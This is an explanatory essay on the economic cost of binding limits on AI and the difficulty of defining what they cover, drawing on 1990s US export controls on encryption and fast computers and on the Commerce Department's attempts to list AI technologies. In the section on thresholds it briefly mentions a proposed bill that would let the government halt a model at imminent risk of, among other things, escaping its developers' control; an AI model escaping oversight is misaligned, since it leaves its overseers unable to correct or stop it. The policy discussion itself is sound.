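# The economic cost of binding limits on AI, and the problem of defining what they cover

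## The argument and the terms it uses

A binding restriction on artificial intelligence is a limit on building, selling or using AI that the law can enforce with penalties. A voluntary pledge is something else, since a company that breaks one pays no fine. Some binding restrictions are mild: a government may require a company to test a large model before release, or to hold a licence before it ships fast chips abroad. The most drastic is a halt, meaning a binding stop, temporary or open-ended, on training more capable frontier models. (A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time.)

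Opponents of binding restrictions make three claims about them:

1. They give up large gains, in income, medicine and science as well as in national power.
2. Governments cannot enforce them, because AI work is easy to hide, easy to move abroad and too valuable for rival states to forgo.
3. Nobody can say exactly which technologies they should cover.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Officials might define a chip perfectly, and smugglers might still carry chips over the border. A government might close every large data centre on its soil, but at ruinous expense.

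But the third claim supports the other two. If lawmakers cannot separate dangerous AI from harmless AI in a statute, they can draw the line broadly, which raises costs because the makers of harmless products then pay for tests, lawyers and delays that protect nobody. Or they can draw it narrowly, and then a developer can avoid the rule with a small change of design. How much the third claim supports the other two depends on how bad the definition is.

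### Early statements

The argument predates the AI systems it now concerns. McGinnis (2010) made it in the law-review essay *Accelerating AI*, in response to Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems who wanted scientists to abandon research that could lead to machines with human-level intelligence. McGinnis compared AI with nuclear weapons, which require large plants, a state's budget and only a few technologies, yet international bodies still could not verify a ban on them. AI could be developed in many ways, with so little equipment that people could do the research "in a garage". A country that gave it up alone would only strengthen the incentive for rogue states to pursue it. Dangerous research would also be hard to define, because nobody can predict which discoveries will drive AI forward, so even a scientist who had sworn to avoid such work could not reliably keep the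 oath. Giving up AI would also mean losing safety benefits, since McGinnis expected it to warn governments about the side effects of other technologies.

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, examined the problem of definition further. Defining AI in a statute as a machine that pursues goals replaces one vague word with another, since even a stamping machine has a goal on a loose reading. Defining it as a machine that acts rationally is both over-inclusive, because it covers harmless chess programs, and under-inclusive, because it misses erratic programs whose unpredictability makes them dangerous. Scherer's own working definition was machines doing tasks that would require intelligence in a human, which he admitted was circular. He also thought a regulator would struggle to find AI development, because contributors may live in several countries and build components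 separately without coordination. A firm that finds the rules too intrusive can also move its laboratory offshore.

Yet Scherer concluded that regulation could work. Courts and agencies routinely handle imprecise terms, and nearly every legal definition covers too much or too little. Large, visible corporations were already doing much of the important work. If computing power proved crucial, he added, governments and big companies might be the only builders of the strongest systems for many years.

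That condition now looks largely met, at least for training frontier models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, according to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Infrastructure on that scale would not fit in a garage. McGinnis's point holds up better for small-scale research and for people who copy or modify a model that somebody else has already trained.

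Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, recommended "permissionless innovation" as the default: inventions should be allowed unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and society should deal with problems as they arise. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that governments were starting to consider regulating AI as a technology, in addition to its particular applications. That shift makes definition matter more, because a rule about AI has to define AI as a whole rather than one application, such as software that sorts job applicants.

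### Who makes the argument in 2026, and who rejects it

Most people who make the argument in 2026 are opposing a halt, and many of them favour some other binding limit. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, said in October that a global pause would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind China. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, agreed that slowing down was not an option. But both support a different binding restriction. Lieu has introduced a bill that would require certain developers to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and Guthrie also backs such a "kill switch" requirement.

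Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He also asks for legislation on risk assessment, audits, outside evaluators inside companies, and speed limits on the use of AI to build its own successors. One version of the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model in that work, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei has an obvious interest in this position, because a halt would stop his company's main business, while the rules he proposes resemble steps that Anthropic says it has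 already begun to take.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, has no such product to protect. He makes all three claims against one bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objects that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI is too broad and would leave the country behind. He also finds the bill naive about benchmarking, the tests that would have to show whether a system had crossed the bill's threshold. He could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years.

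Other critics object to regulation more broadly. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* opposes new state laws, arguing that AI is a collection of different computational methods, so rules for it end up too broad or too narrow. The law-review article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) concludes that law must not try to keep up with technology at all, and prefers the general tools of the common law, which judges adapt case by case. President Trump has called the demands for regulation a "hoax".

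The opinion piece in Common Dreams about public offerings identifies a gap in the common-law answer. When a chemical plant explodes, insurance and liability can compensate the victims. Nobody could pay for a catastrophe on the scale of humanity, so only preventive measures remain: licences, independent tests and legal authority to stop. This is also an argument against permissionless innovation, though only for harms of that size. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes the claim about cost. He points out that companies still invent drugs under regulation, but have to make them safe and effective. The parallel is fair, but drug approval also takes years and a good deal of money, and patients who wait bear some of the burden.

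On enforcement, Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* rejects the objection that the United States and China each fear falling behind too much to sustain a pause. Employees of several AI companies were more cautious in a statement that Fortune (2026) covered in July. They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing development, which implies that the present tools are inadequate. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said that development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, named competition, the profit motive and Trump's resistance as the obstacles. The first two are reasons to doubt that companies will restrain themselves, so they support the case for binding law at least as much as the case against it.

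The politics may change. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined the calls for a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

Even proof that binding limits would be very expensive would not persuade everyone to oppose them. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht opposes a pause but concedes that people who expect an existential catastrophe will often find the economic and strategic harm bearable. He therefore addresses their concern about safety, arguing that a pause, as governments would probably carry it out, would set safety back.

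### Compute, weights and licences

To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through it and adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. To run the model, a computer applies the finished weights to a user's request. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips weeks or months. Answering one request takes a tiny fraction of that computation, though the total grows large when millions of people use the model. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing, so once a developer has published the weights, no later law can recall every copy.

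Compute is the computing capacity used to train or run a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. It is often confused with FLOPS, with a capital S, which usually means operations per second. Scherer gives 10^18 operations per second for an "exascale" supercomputer and 5 × 10^10 for a typical laptop of 2012. At full speed, the supercomputer would perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and the laptop would take about 5.5 million years to perform the same number.

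A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties or bans apply. EU and California law both use such thresholds. For chips, the American rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000.

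Chips fall under export control, a much older kind of rule. An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how go to certain places or people. Officials write a control list, describing each item and often setting a technical limit, such as a speed. If an exporter finds its product on the list, it checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use, and applies for a licence where the rules require one. Officials then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale. The list, the licences, the inspections and the penalties together make up a control regime.

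Such a regime can fail because its list covers the wrong items, or through diversion, when correctly listed items reach a buyer or use that the rules forbid. A better definition would fix only the first problem.

### Five kinds of cost

People who say that a restriction costs too much may mean any of five costs, each borne by a different party.

**Compliance cost** is what regulated parties spend to meet a rule, such as on testers, lawyers and record-keeping. The developer pays first and passes some of the cost on to customers. This spending is a real loss to society because the people doing the compliance work could have done other work. Fixed costs also weigh most on small firms, and if small firms drop out, the survivors can charge more. That price increase is separate from compliance cost and is partly a transfer from customers to the surviving firms. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders's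 AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, a partisan opinion piece, predicts this result for AI by analogy with India's old licensing system, in which big businesses turned licences into a competitive advantage.

**Lost sales** are a loss to the seller, but the missing revenue overstates that loss. Suppose a chipmaker must refuse a $100 million order that would have cost $60 million to fill. It loses $40 million in profit. If a foreign competitor fills the order at the same price and cost, the profit moves abroad and the world as a whole loses nothing. The buyer also still gets its chips, so the control achieves little. If nobody fills the order, the seller's profit and the buyer's benefit are both lost, which is a loss to society unless the chips would have done harm.

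**Forgone output** means the goods, services and discoveries that would have existed without the restriction. The loss falls on would-be users, most of whom never learn of it. None of it is a transfer, though output that arrives late is a smaller loss than output that never arrives. Thierer, in testimony to a House subcommittee, warned that the combined pressure of European and state rules would keep Americans from "enjoying the fruits of the AI revolution", and Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that rigid rules could stifle the technology before anyone understands its benefits. Both are predictions by opponents of regulation, not measurements. Some writers include safety research in the loss. Koopman and Frazier (2026) argue that people come to understand a technology only by building and deploying it, and the essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* notes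 that AI alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study before GPT-3 appeared in 2020.

**Enforcement cost** falls on taxpayers, who pay for licensing officers, inspectors and courts. This is also a real loss, whereas fines are a transfer from the offender to the treasury.

**Ground lost to rivals** is a cost to the restricting country. The commercial part is mostly the same loss as the lost sales, so a total of the five costs should count it only once. The security part is a loss to the world only if the rival uses its lead to do harm or is less careful. The Cato Institute (2026) makes a version of this security argument about cyberattacks, saying that a pause would take away defenders' technological lead and let attackers catch up.

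An article in Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. American denial of access may have hastened this, as the article suggests, but the article also reports that the Chinese models cost a fraction of what their rivals do, which would attract users under any export policy. The figure also excludes customers who buy directly from an American developer.

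### What a badly drawn line costs

Lawmakers care about how dangerous a model is, but they can't measure that directly, so they write the law around a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for danger. The usual proxy is training compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins. However, some large models are harmless, and some smaller ones are dangerous.

A hypothetical example shows how the errors cost money. Of 200 models, 10 are dangerous, and compliance costs developers $2 million for each model above the threshold.

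| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 8 | 5 |
| Harmless models caught | 30 | 6 |
| Dangerous models missed | 2 | 5 |
| Total compliance cost | $76 million | $22 million |
| Cost per dangerous model caught | $9.5 million | $4.4 million |

The high threshold costs less than half as much per dangerous model caught as the low one, but it misses half of the dangerous models. Lowering the threshold costs another $54 million and catches three more, or $18 million each. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm one such model would do. The high threshold is clearly better if the harm would be a few stolen passwords, but $18 million is trivial compared with the harm of an epidemic.

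The high threshold works less well when developers avoid it. Suppose the developers of two of the five dangerous models above it cut their training runs to finish just below it. The rule then covers nine models at a total cost of $18 million, but only three of them are dangerous. The cost per dangerous model covered rises to $6 million, and the rule leaves seven dangerous models uncovered. The low threshold is harder to avoid this way because a developer has to give up much more computation to get under it.

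A law can set its threshold by capability instead of compute, but then Marcus's objection about benchmarks applies. It can also set the threshold by harm. Anthropic has proposed such a bill to Congress, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developers' control. Very few harmless models would fall under this rule, but the Commerce Department would have to take its case to federal judges in Washington when the danger was already imminent.

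## US export limits on encryption and fast computers in the 1990s

A threshold can become less useful as technology advances, a possibility that the invented example of 200 models left out. Two US export controls of the 1990s illustrate the problem. One limited the strength of the encryption that companies could sell abroad, and the other limited the speed of computers. Each set a single number as its threshold, and officials repeatedly raised both numbers.

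Both controls originated in the Cold War. The United States and its allies coordinated their export lists through CoCom, a committee that tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom dissolved in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser group founded in 1996, took over setting common lists, but each member decides which licences to grant.

### Why officials measured encryption by key length

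Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a string of binary digits, or bits. An eavesdropper who finds no flaw in the method can still try every possible key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. Vendors know the key length of their own products, officials can check it, and it directly affects how hard an intercepted message is to read, which is what intelligence agencies cared about.

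The fullest account of the export limits on encryption is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress. American law then classed most encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which had no deadline for deciding and whose decisions courts could not review. Some products could move to the Commerce Department's list, which had much lighter rules. From 1992, under an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, mass-market programs qualified for that list if they used one of two named algorithms with keys of no more than 40 bits. To check a program, the State Department sent the vendor test data and a key, and the vendor had to return the correctly encrypted result.

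The council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Keys of that length soon proved weak. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did it in the same time with one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. The two sides fought so hard over the difference between 40 and 56 bits because the longer keys were far harder to break. At the same rate, the student's machine would have needed some 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key.

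Officials first loosened the limit through exceptions. Banks could use encryption of any strength for money transactions, and foreign subsidiaries of American firms could usually get licences for stronger products, often with the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES). In August 1995 the Clinton administration proposed lighter treatment for keys of up to 64 bits if they were "properly escrowed", meaning that an approved party held a copy. Industry disliked this condition. At the end of 1996 the administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list and let vendors export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way to recover keys. In 1998 it dropped that requirement. In January 2000 it removed the limit on key length for most non-government customers outside embargoed countries, subject to a one-time technical review.

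### Foreign products, published code and American users

Critics said the control was pointless because foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The National Research Council found this survey less persuasive than the critics did. The company had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it listed, and the brochures for several of them described poor security. One British product allowed six-character passwords of digits and case-insensitive letters. That gives about 2.2 billion possibilities, equivalent to a 31-bit key, although longer passwords could produce the full 56 bits. A product could therefore count as strong by key length and still protect its users less than the 40-bit keys that Washington allowed for export.

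Most people also use whatever encryption comes with the browser or word processor they buy, rather than looking for a separate encryption program. A study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign maker. American companies accounted for over half of the world's sales of information technology. Foreign encryption products did exist, but they mostly served people who already knew they wanted encryption.

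The limits were harder to apply to published code. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who now argues for state AI laws, printed working encryption code in his book *Applied Cryptography*. The State Department let another programmer export the book but not a disk containing the same code. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and somebody else posted it on the internet. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for possible export violations and closed the case in January 1996 without charges.

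The council saw some logic in both decisions. Typing in code from a book gives an adversary one more chance to make a mistake, and controls meant to cause delay work by adding such steps. Two copies of PGP abroad posed no threat, but 20 million might. The council also admitted that the regime, when pushed to an extreme, looked "manifestly ridiculous". The controls were also being challenged in court by Dan Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics. In April 1996 a federal judge in California allowed his case to go ahead, holding that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment.

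The 40-bit figure was precise, but the rules were vague about which products they covered. The State Department and the NSA claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but let users plug it in, although the regulations did not mention such programs. Nobody knew for certain whether putting a program on an American website counted as exporting it. Software that only checked a user's identity was supposed to be exempt from the munitions rules, but most sites that offered Kerberos, a widely used program of this kind, removed all its encryption code to avoid trouble, which made it less useful for checking identity.

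The export limits also weakened encryption for American users, even though the law did not limit encryption within the United States. Vendors preferred to make one version of a product for all markets, and Microsoft planned to ship a version of Windows with a 40-bit module worldwide. Netscape sold a boxed browser with keys of up to 128 bits in North America, but far more Americans used its downloadable 40-bit version because it was easier to get. Estimates of lost sales do not include this unintended loss of security.

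The council's general lesson was that companies design their products right up to a precise threshold, but cannot plan when officials keep discretion. The encryption regime had both problems, because it combined an exact limit at 40 bits with case-by-case decisions above it, and officials could keep their reasons secret. Vendors often gave up after informal talks and never applied, so the high approval rate that officials often cited was nearly useless as evidence.

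### The estimates of lost sales

Three trade groups that wanted looser rules produced the best-known figures for what the export limits on encryption cost. The Software Publishers Association and the Business Software Alliance represented software companies, and the Computer Systems Policy Project represented computer makers.

| Sponsor | Estimate | How the sponsor reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association | $160 million lost in 1993 | A survey by the National Computer Security Association, which added up known losses |
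| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion "at risk" in 1993 | Revenue of US companies that could not sell software with DES-strength encryption worldwide |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion in 2000 on encryption products, and $30–60 billion on the computer systems sold with them | A projection, made in 1995, of revenue exposed to the control |

The highest figure is 375 times the lowest, mostly because the sponsors were counting different things. The survey counted losses that companies knew about. The other two counted revenue that might be affected, a much looser measure. The National Research Council explained why even a single lost sale is hard to identify. A foreign customer may reject an American bid because of weak encryption or a high price, and usually does not say which. Some customers never invite an American bid. It is also unclear how much of a lost sale to count.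 Companies bought Lotus Notes, for example, so that their staff could work together, but would not have accepted it without encryption. If the control blocks such a sale, the vendor loses the price of the whole product, although encryption is a small part of it.

The council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It accepted that the market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year and expected that figure to grow. National security officials thought the vendors' claims were considerably overstated, but the vendors could point to real cases, including a company that said it had lost a third of its revenue. All these figures are for revenue, which overstates the sellers' loss, and some of the money went to other suppliers. For example, when the State Department delayed an export of encryption for an American bank's branch in China because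 of China's human rights record, a Swiss firm won the contract.

Later sales did not confirm any of the three estimates, and could hardly have done so. The first counted past losses, and the second was a snapshot of revenue at risk. The third forecast what a continuing control would put at risk in 2000, but the government lifted most of the control that January, so actual sales that year came from a market largely free of it. The Niskanen Center (2015), a think tank, later documented enormous growth in commerce that depends on encryption, starting from online sales of only $100 million in 1994. That growth shows that the technology became very valuable, but it is little help in estimating how much American vendors lost while the limit applied.

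*Confronting a Crisis*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, also repeated the largest estimate less carefully. It warned that American makers of encryption might lose up to $60 billion of sales by 2000 because of the controls. That figure matches the top of the Computer Systems Policy Project's range for whole computer systems. The project's upper figure for encryption products was $6 billion, which it described as exposure, meaning an amount at risk rather than an expected loss.

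### What delay gained for intelligence

The officials who ran the encryption control said their aim was to delay the spread of encryption, which they did not expect to stop. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign messages would shrink in the long run. On this view, a limit that rises every few years has not failed, because each year of delay gives intelligence agencies another year of messages they can read.

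There is decent evidence that the control delayed the spread of encryption abroad. The National Research Council concluded that it had clearly cut foreign sales of American products with encryption, and that foreign vendors had not filled the gap. Supporters of the control added that a significant share of the traffic intercepted around the world was still unencrypted. But few Americans used encryption either, though it was legal for them to do so, so part of the delay came from lack of interest. The major powers wrote their own ciphers, which American export rules could not affect, so the delay must have been most useful against smaller states, companies and individuals that relied on commercial software.

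None of this measures what the agencies learned from the messages they could still read. The council weighed that benefit against the growing need of businesses and citizens to protect their information, and concluded that American policy should encourage the widespread use of cryptography. One reason was that national security also suffers when foreigners can steal companies' secrets.

### How officials measured a computer's speed

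In 1991, the Commerce Department began measuring computers by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The maker calculated this from the design, without running the machine. For each processor, the maker multiplied the number of operations it could theoretically complete per second by 1/3 + L/96, where L is the length of the numbers in bits, and then combined the results for all the processors. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds. TPP, the measure now used for AI chips, also adjusts for bit length.

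In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while exports to countries such as Iran and Libya were practically banned. The disputes were mostly about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. These were the speeds above which an exporter needed a licence for that tier:

| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
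|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In six years the limit rose 27-fold for civilian buyers and 95-fold for military ones, mostly because ordinary computers had become faster. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market microprocessor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so a single retail chip exceeded the 1996 limit for military buyers. Most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service report *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Without the increases, the government would have had to license exports of ordinary office computers.

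The speed limit began as a proxy for military danger, but officials set each new one mainly by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. They chose 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected eight-processor machines with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. They later raised the limit to 190,000 in anticipation of systems with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, as IT World Canada reported.

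### Clusters, and a new formula

Buyers could also get around the limit by networking ordinary computers into a cluster, which divides a problem among them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, called the control ineffective for this reason in *Export Controls* (2000). Engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president had just announced. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. A research centre in India, a third-tier country, already had a cluster.

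The figure of 70,000 probably overstates the performance of clusters, because adding up processors ignores the time they spend handing out work and exchanging results. GAO noted that clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel computers. Some problems cannot be divided, and a control on the specialised machines that solve them could still have worked. The industry estimated the market for those machines at around 300 a year. Clusters also take a lot of labour to run, though skilled labour was cheap in India and China.

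GAO objected to the measure itself as well. MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out the speed of fetching data from memory or moving it between components. Government, industry and academic experts had already found at a 1997 meeting that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. GAO collected a dozen alternatives, but most had obvious faults. Officials could count processors, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. They could use a standard speed test, but designers might build machines to defeat it. They could attach monitoring devices to exported computers, but buyers might tamper with them, and the devices would not show whether a computer was running a weapons calculation or a weather forecast.

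The Commerce Department convened a panel of experts, as GAO had recommended, and the panel chose a formula called adjusted peak performance. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on the change in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department's export-control office, put it into force in April 2006. The new formula counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. It multiplies that count by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were typical of specialised supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others. The result is measured in weighted teraflops, and the limit was 0.75. A machine with ordinary processors could perform 2.5 trillion operations a second before it needed an export licence, and a vector machine about 0.83 trillion.

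This definition was better because it separated rare machines from common ones. But it still applied to each computer as sold, so it could not stop a buyer from linking several afterwards. Officials also kept a poor record of how they picked the number. GAO's auditors wrote in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) that they could not determine why the government chose 0.75 over the other limits it considered. Since 2002, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions. Under the new limit, 28 of them would have needed no licence.

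### The cost and the military value of the computer control

The evidence from the 1990s does not support computer makers' warnings that the limits would hand sales to foreign rivals. In 1998 GAO's *Export Controls*, a summary of testimony to Congress, recorded that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in third-tier countries. Russia, China and India built fast computers of their own, but GAO believed that their capabilities were limited. This finding does not count sales that neither American nor foreign companies made, or the cost of compliance. After 1996, exporters had to decide for themselves whether a sale needed a licence, which meant judging whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military. GAO found that this distinction was difficult to draw and that exporters' reports to the government on their buyers were incomplete.

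The case for the control rested on the use of fast computers in weapons development. The House Select Committee that investigated China judged in *High Performance Computers* (1999) that China had been using such machines for nuclear weapons work. The committee considered computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more useful for designing warheads, though not necessary. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion also requires data from real tests. But a country that has such data, as China does, can use a fast computer to improve its warheads with fewer tests, and so hide its progress. If the committee was right about 2,000 MTOPS, the control had lost most of its value for that purpose by 2000, when a single retail processor exceeded that speed.

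Nobody established how much the delay was worth before then. A 1997 law required the president to assess the effect on national security whenever he raised the limit. The August 2000 justification covered 22 military uses of computers, but a study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 that ran at or below the new limit. The study's researchers had asked the government which countries could use fast computers for military purposes, and had received few answers. GAO recommended a proper assessment in 1998 and was still asking for one in 2006.

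By then the Defense Department had replied that an assessment would take too much time and money. It also told GAO that computers last three to six years on average, so many of the machines already exported were becoming obsolete. This can be read as an argument for delaying exports, because a rival that waits five years for a machine gets one the American military no longer relies on. GAO answered that a computer too old for the American government might still be militarily useful to another country.

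## The US attempt to list AI technologies for control

Officials could define controls on encryption and fast computers with numerical thresholds, although those thresholds became outdated. In 2018 Congress gave the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the harder job of identifying what to control in fields that had no such thresholds. For AI, BIS began with a list of research fields so broad that it covered chess programs. It later controlled one narrow kind of mapping software, and then the weights of the largest closed models, but never enforced the control on weights.

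### The mandate

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill, required BIS and other departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and authorised BIS to control their export. Congress did not define these technologies, as the law firm Covington pointed out in *Commerce Requests Comment on Criteria for Identifying Emerging Technologies* (2018). It required only that they be essential to national security and not already covered by existing controls. Congress also wanted identification to be a regular, ongoing process, according to Jones Day's *The Emerging List of "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"* (2018). The government used the act again in June 2026, against two Anthropic models.

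Before listing a technology, officials had to consider how far other countries had developed it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread abroad. Limiting the spread of AI is hard because researchers publish most of the basic methods in papers and textbooks. Export controls did little to stop printed encryption code in the 1990s. BIS also said it did not want authority over "fundamental research", which its rules exempt. It could therefore hope to control companies' products and unpublished know-how, but not the ideas behind them.

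When BIS lists a technology, it must at a minimum require a licence to export it to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. The technology also becomes a "critical technology" for the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies, and some of those companies must declare their deals to the committee. If BIS had listed "computer vision", a start-up that sorts photographs might have needed a licence to sell in China and a government filing to take money from a Canadian investor.

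### Eleven headings for AI

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its first list in November 2018, in *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. The list had 14 categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight, and the category for AI and machine learning had 11 entries. The first two columns below give the entries and BIS's examples. The third gives ordinary products that fit the wording of the entries.

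| Entry | BIS's examples | Ordinary products that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and deep learning | Brain modelling, time series prediction, classification | Spam filters, sales forecasts |
| Evolution and genetic computation | Genetic algorithms, genetic programming | Software that plans delivery routes |
| Reinforcement learning | None | Recommendation systems that learn from clicks |
| Computer vision | Object recognition, image understanding | Phone cameras that focus on faces |
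| Expert systems | Decision support, teaching systems | Tax software, language courses |
| Speech and audio processing | Speech recognition and production | Dictation programs, spoken driving directions |
| Natural language processing | Machine translation | Grammar checkers, web translation |
| Planning | Scheduling, game playing | Staff rotas, chess programs |
| Audio and video manipulation | Voice cloning, deepfakes | Film dubbing, face-swapping filters |
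| AI cloud technologies | None | Rented machine-learning services |
| AI chipsets | None | Processors in many phones |

Scherer had warned that a legal definition of AI might cover harmless chess programs, and BIS listed game playing under planning. BIS also placed some AI technologies outside the AI category, listing "automated analysis algorithms" under data analytics, faceprints under surveillance, and swarming under robotics.

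The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the categories "representative" and never proposed to control everything on the list. It asked the public which specific technologies within the categories mattered for national security, what criteria to use, how a control would affect American leadership, and how to define "emerging technology." BIS gave people a month to answer, then extended the deadline.

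The over-inclusion was only potential, but it shows the problem with listing AI by method. The entries contain no measure of speed, accuracy or size. An exporter in 1996 could check whether a computer fell below a limit of 2,000 MTOPS, but a company that sells image-recognition software has no such limit to check, and all its products are computer vision. The entries also don't specify a purpose, so they cover a method whether it is used to sort holiday photographs or to pick out tanks, though only the second use is of much interest to a defence ministry.

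### The four criteria for mapping software

In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put export controls on software that can pick out objects such as vehicles in geospatial imagery, meaning pictures of the ground such as satellite photographs. *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The controlled software trains a deep convolutional neural network, a program with many layers that learns visual patterns from examples, to find objects in these pictures and in point clouds, which are sets of data points that can map the shape of a surface.

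The software had to be "specially designed" for this purpose, which probably excluded general toolkits for image recognition. It also had to meet all four of the following criteria, so a product that failed any one of them was outside the entry:

1. **It has a graphical interface in which the user identifies objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative samples.** Positive samples show the object and negative ones do not. A program that an analyst runs by typing commands, or that imports pictures somebody has already labelled, lacks this feature.
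2. **It makes the positive samples more alike by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.** The criterion names all three adjustments. A program that leaves the colours alone does not meet it.
3. **It trains a deep convolutional neural network on the samples.** A program with a finished network and no means of training a new one falls outside, as does a program that trains some other kind of network.
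4. **It uses the trained network to find objects by matching their rotational pattern with that of the positive samples.** A program that finds the same objects without comparing rotation escapes. So, on a plain reading, does a program that only trains the network and leaves the search to separate software.

This definition is far more specific than "computer vision". A vendor could read the entry and know whether it applied, and few harmless products would meet all four criteria by accident. But a vendor could also avoid the control easily. Removing a colour adjustment from mapping software may sacrifice very little, since the program can still find vehicles, whereas cutting a training run to get under a compute threshold sacrifices more of a model's capability. BIS had described how one sort of product worked, but foreign armies presumably care more about what such a product finds.

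The cost was probably small too. BIS did not expect the control to materially increase the number of filings. Although BIS was forecasting the effect of its own control, the forecast is believable because the entry is so narrow.

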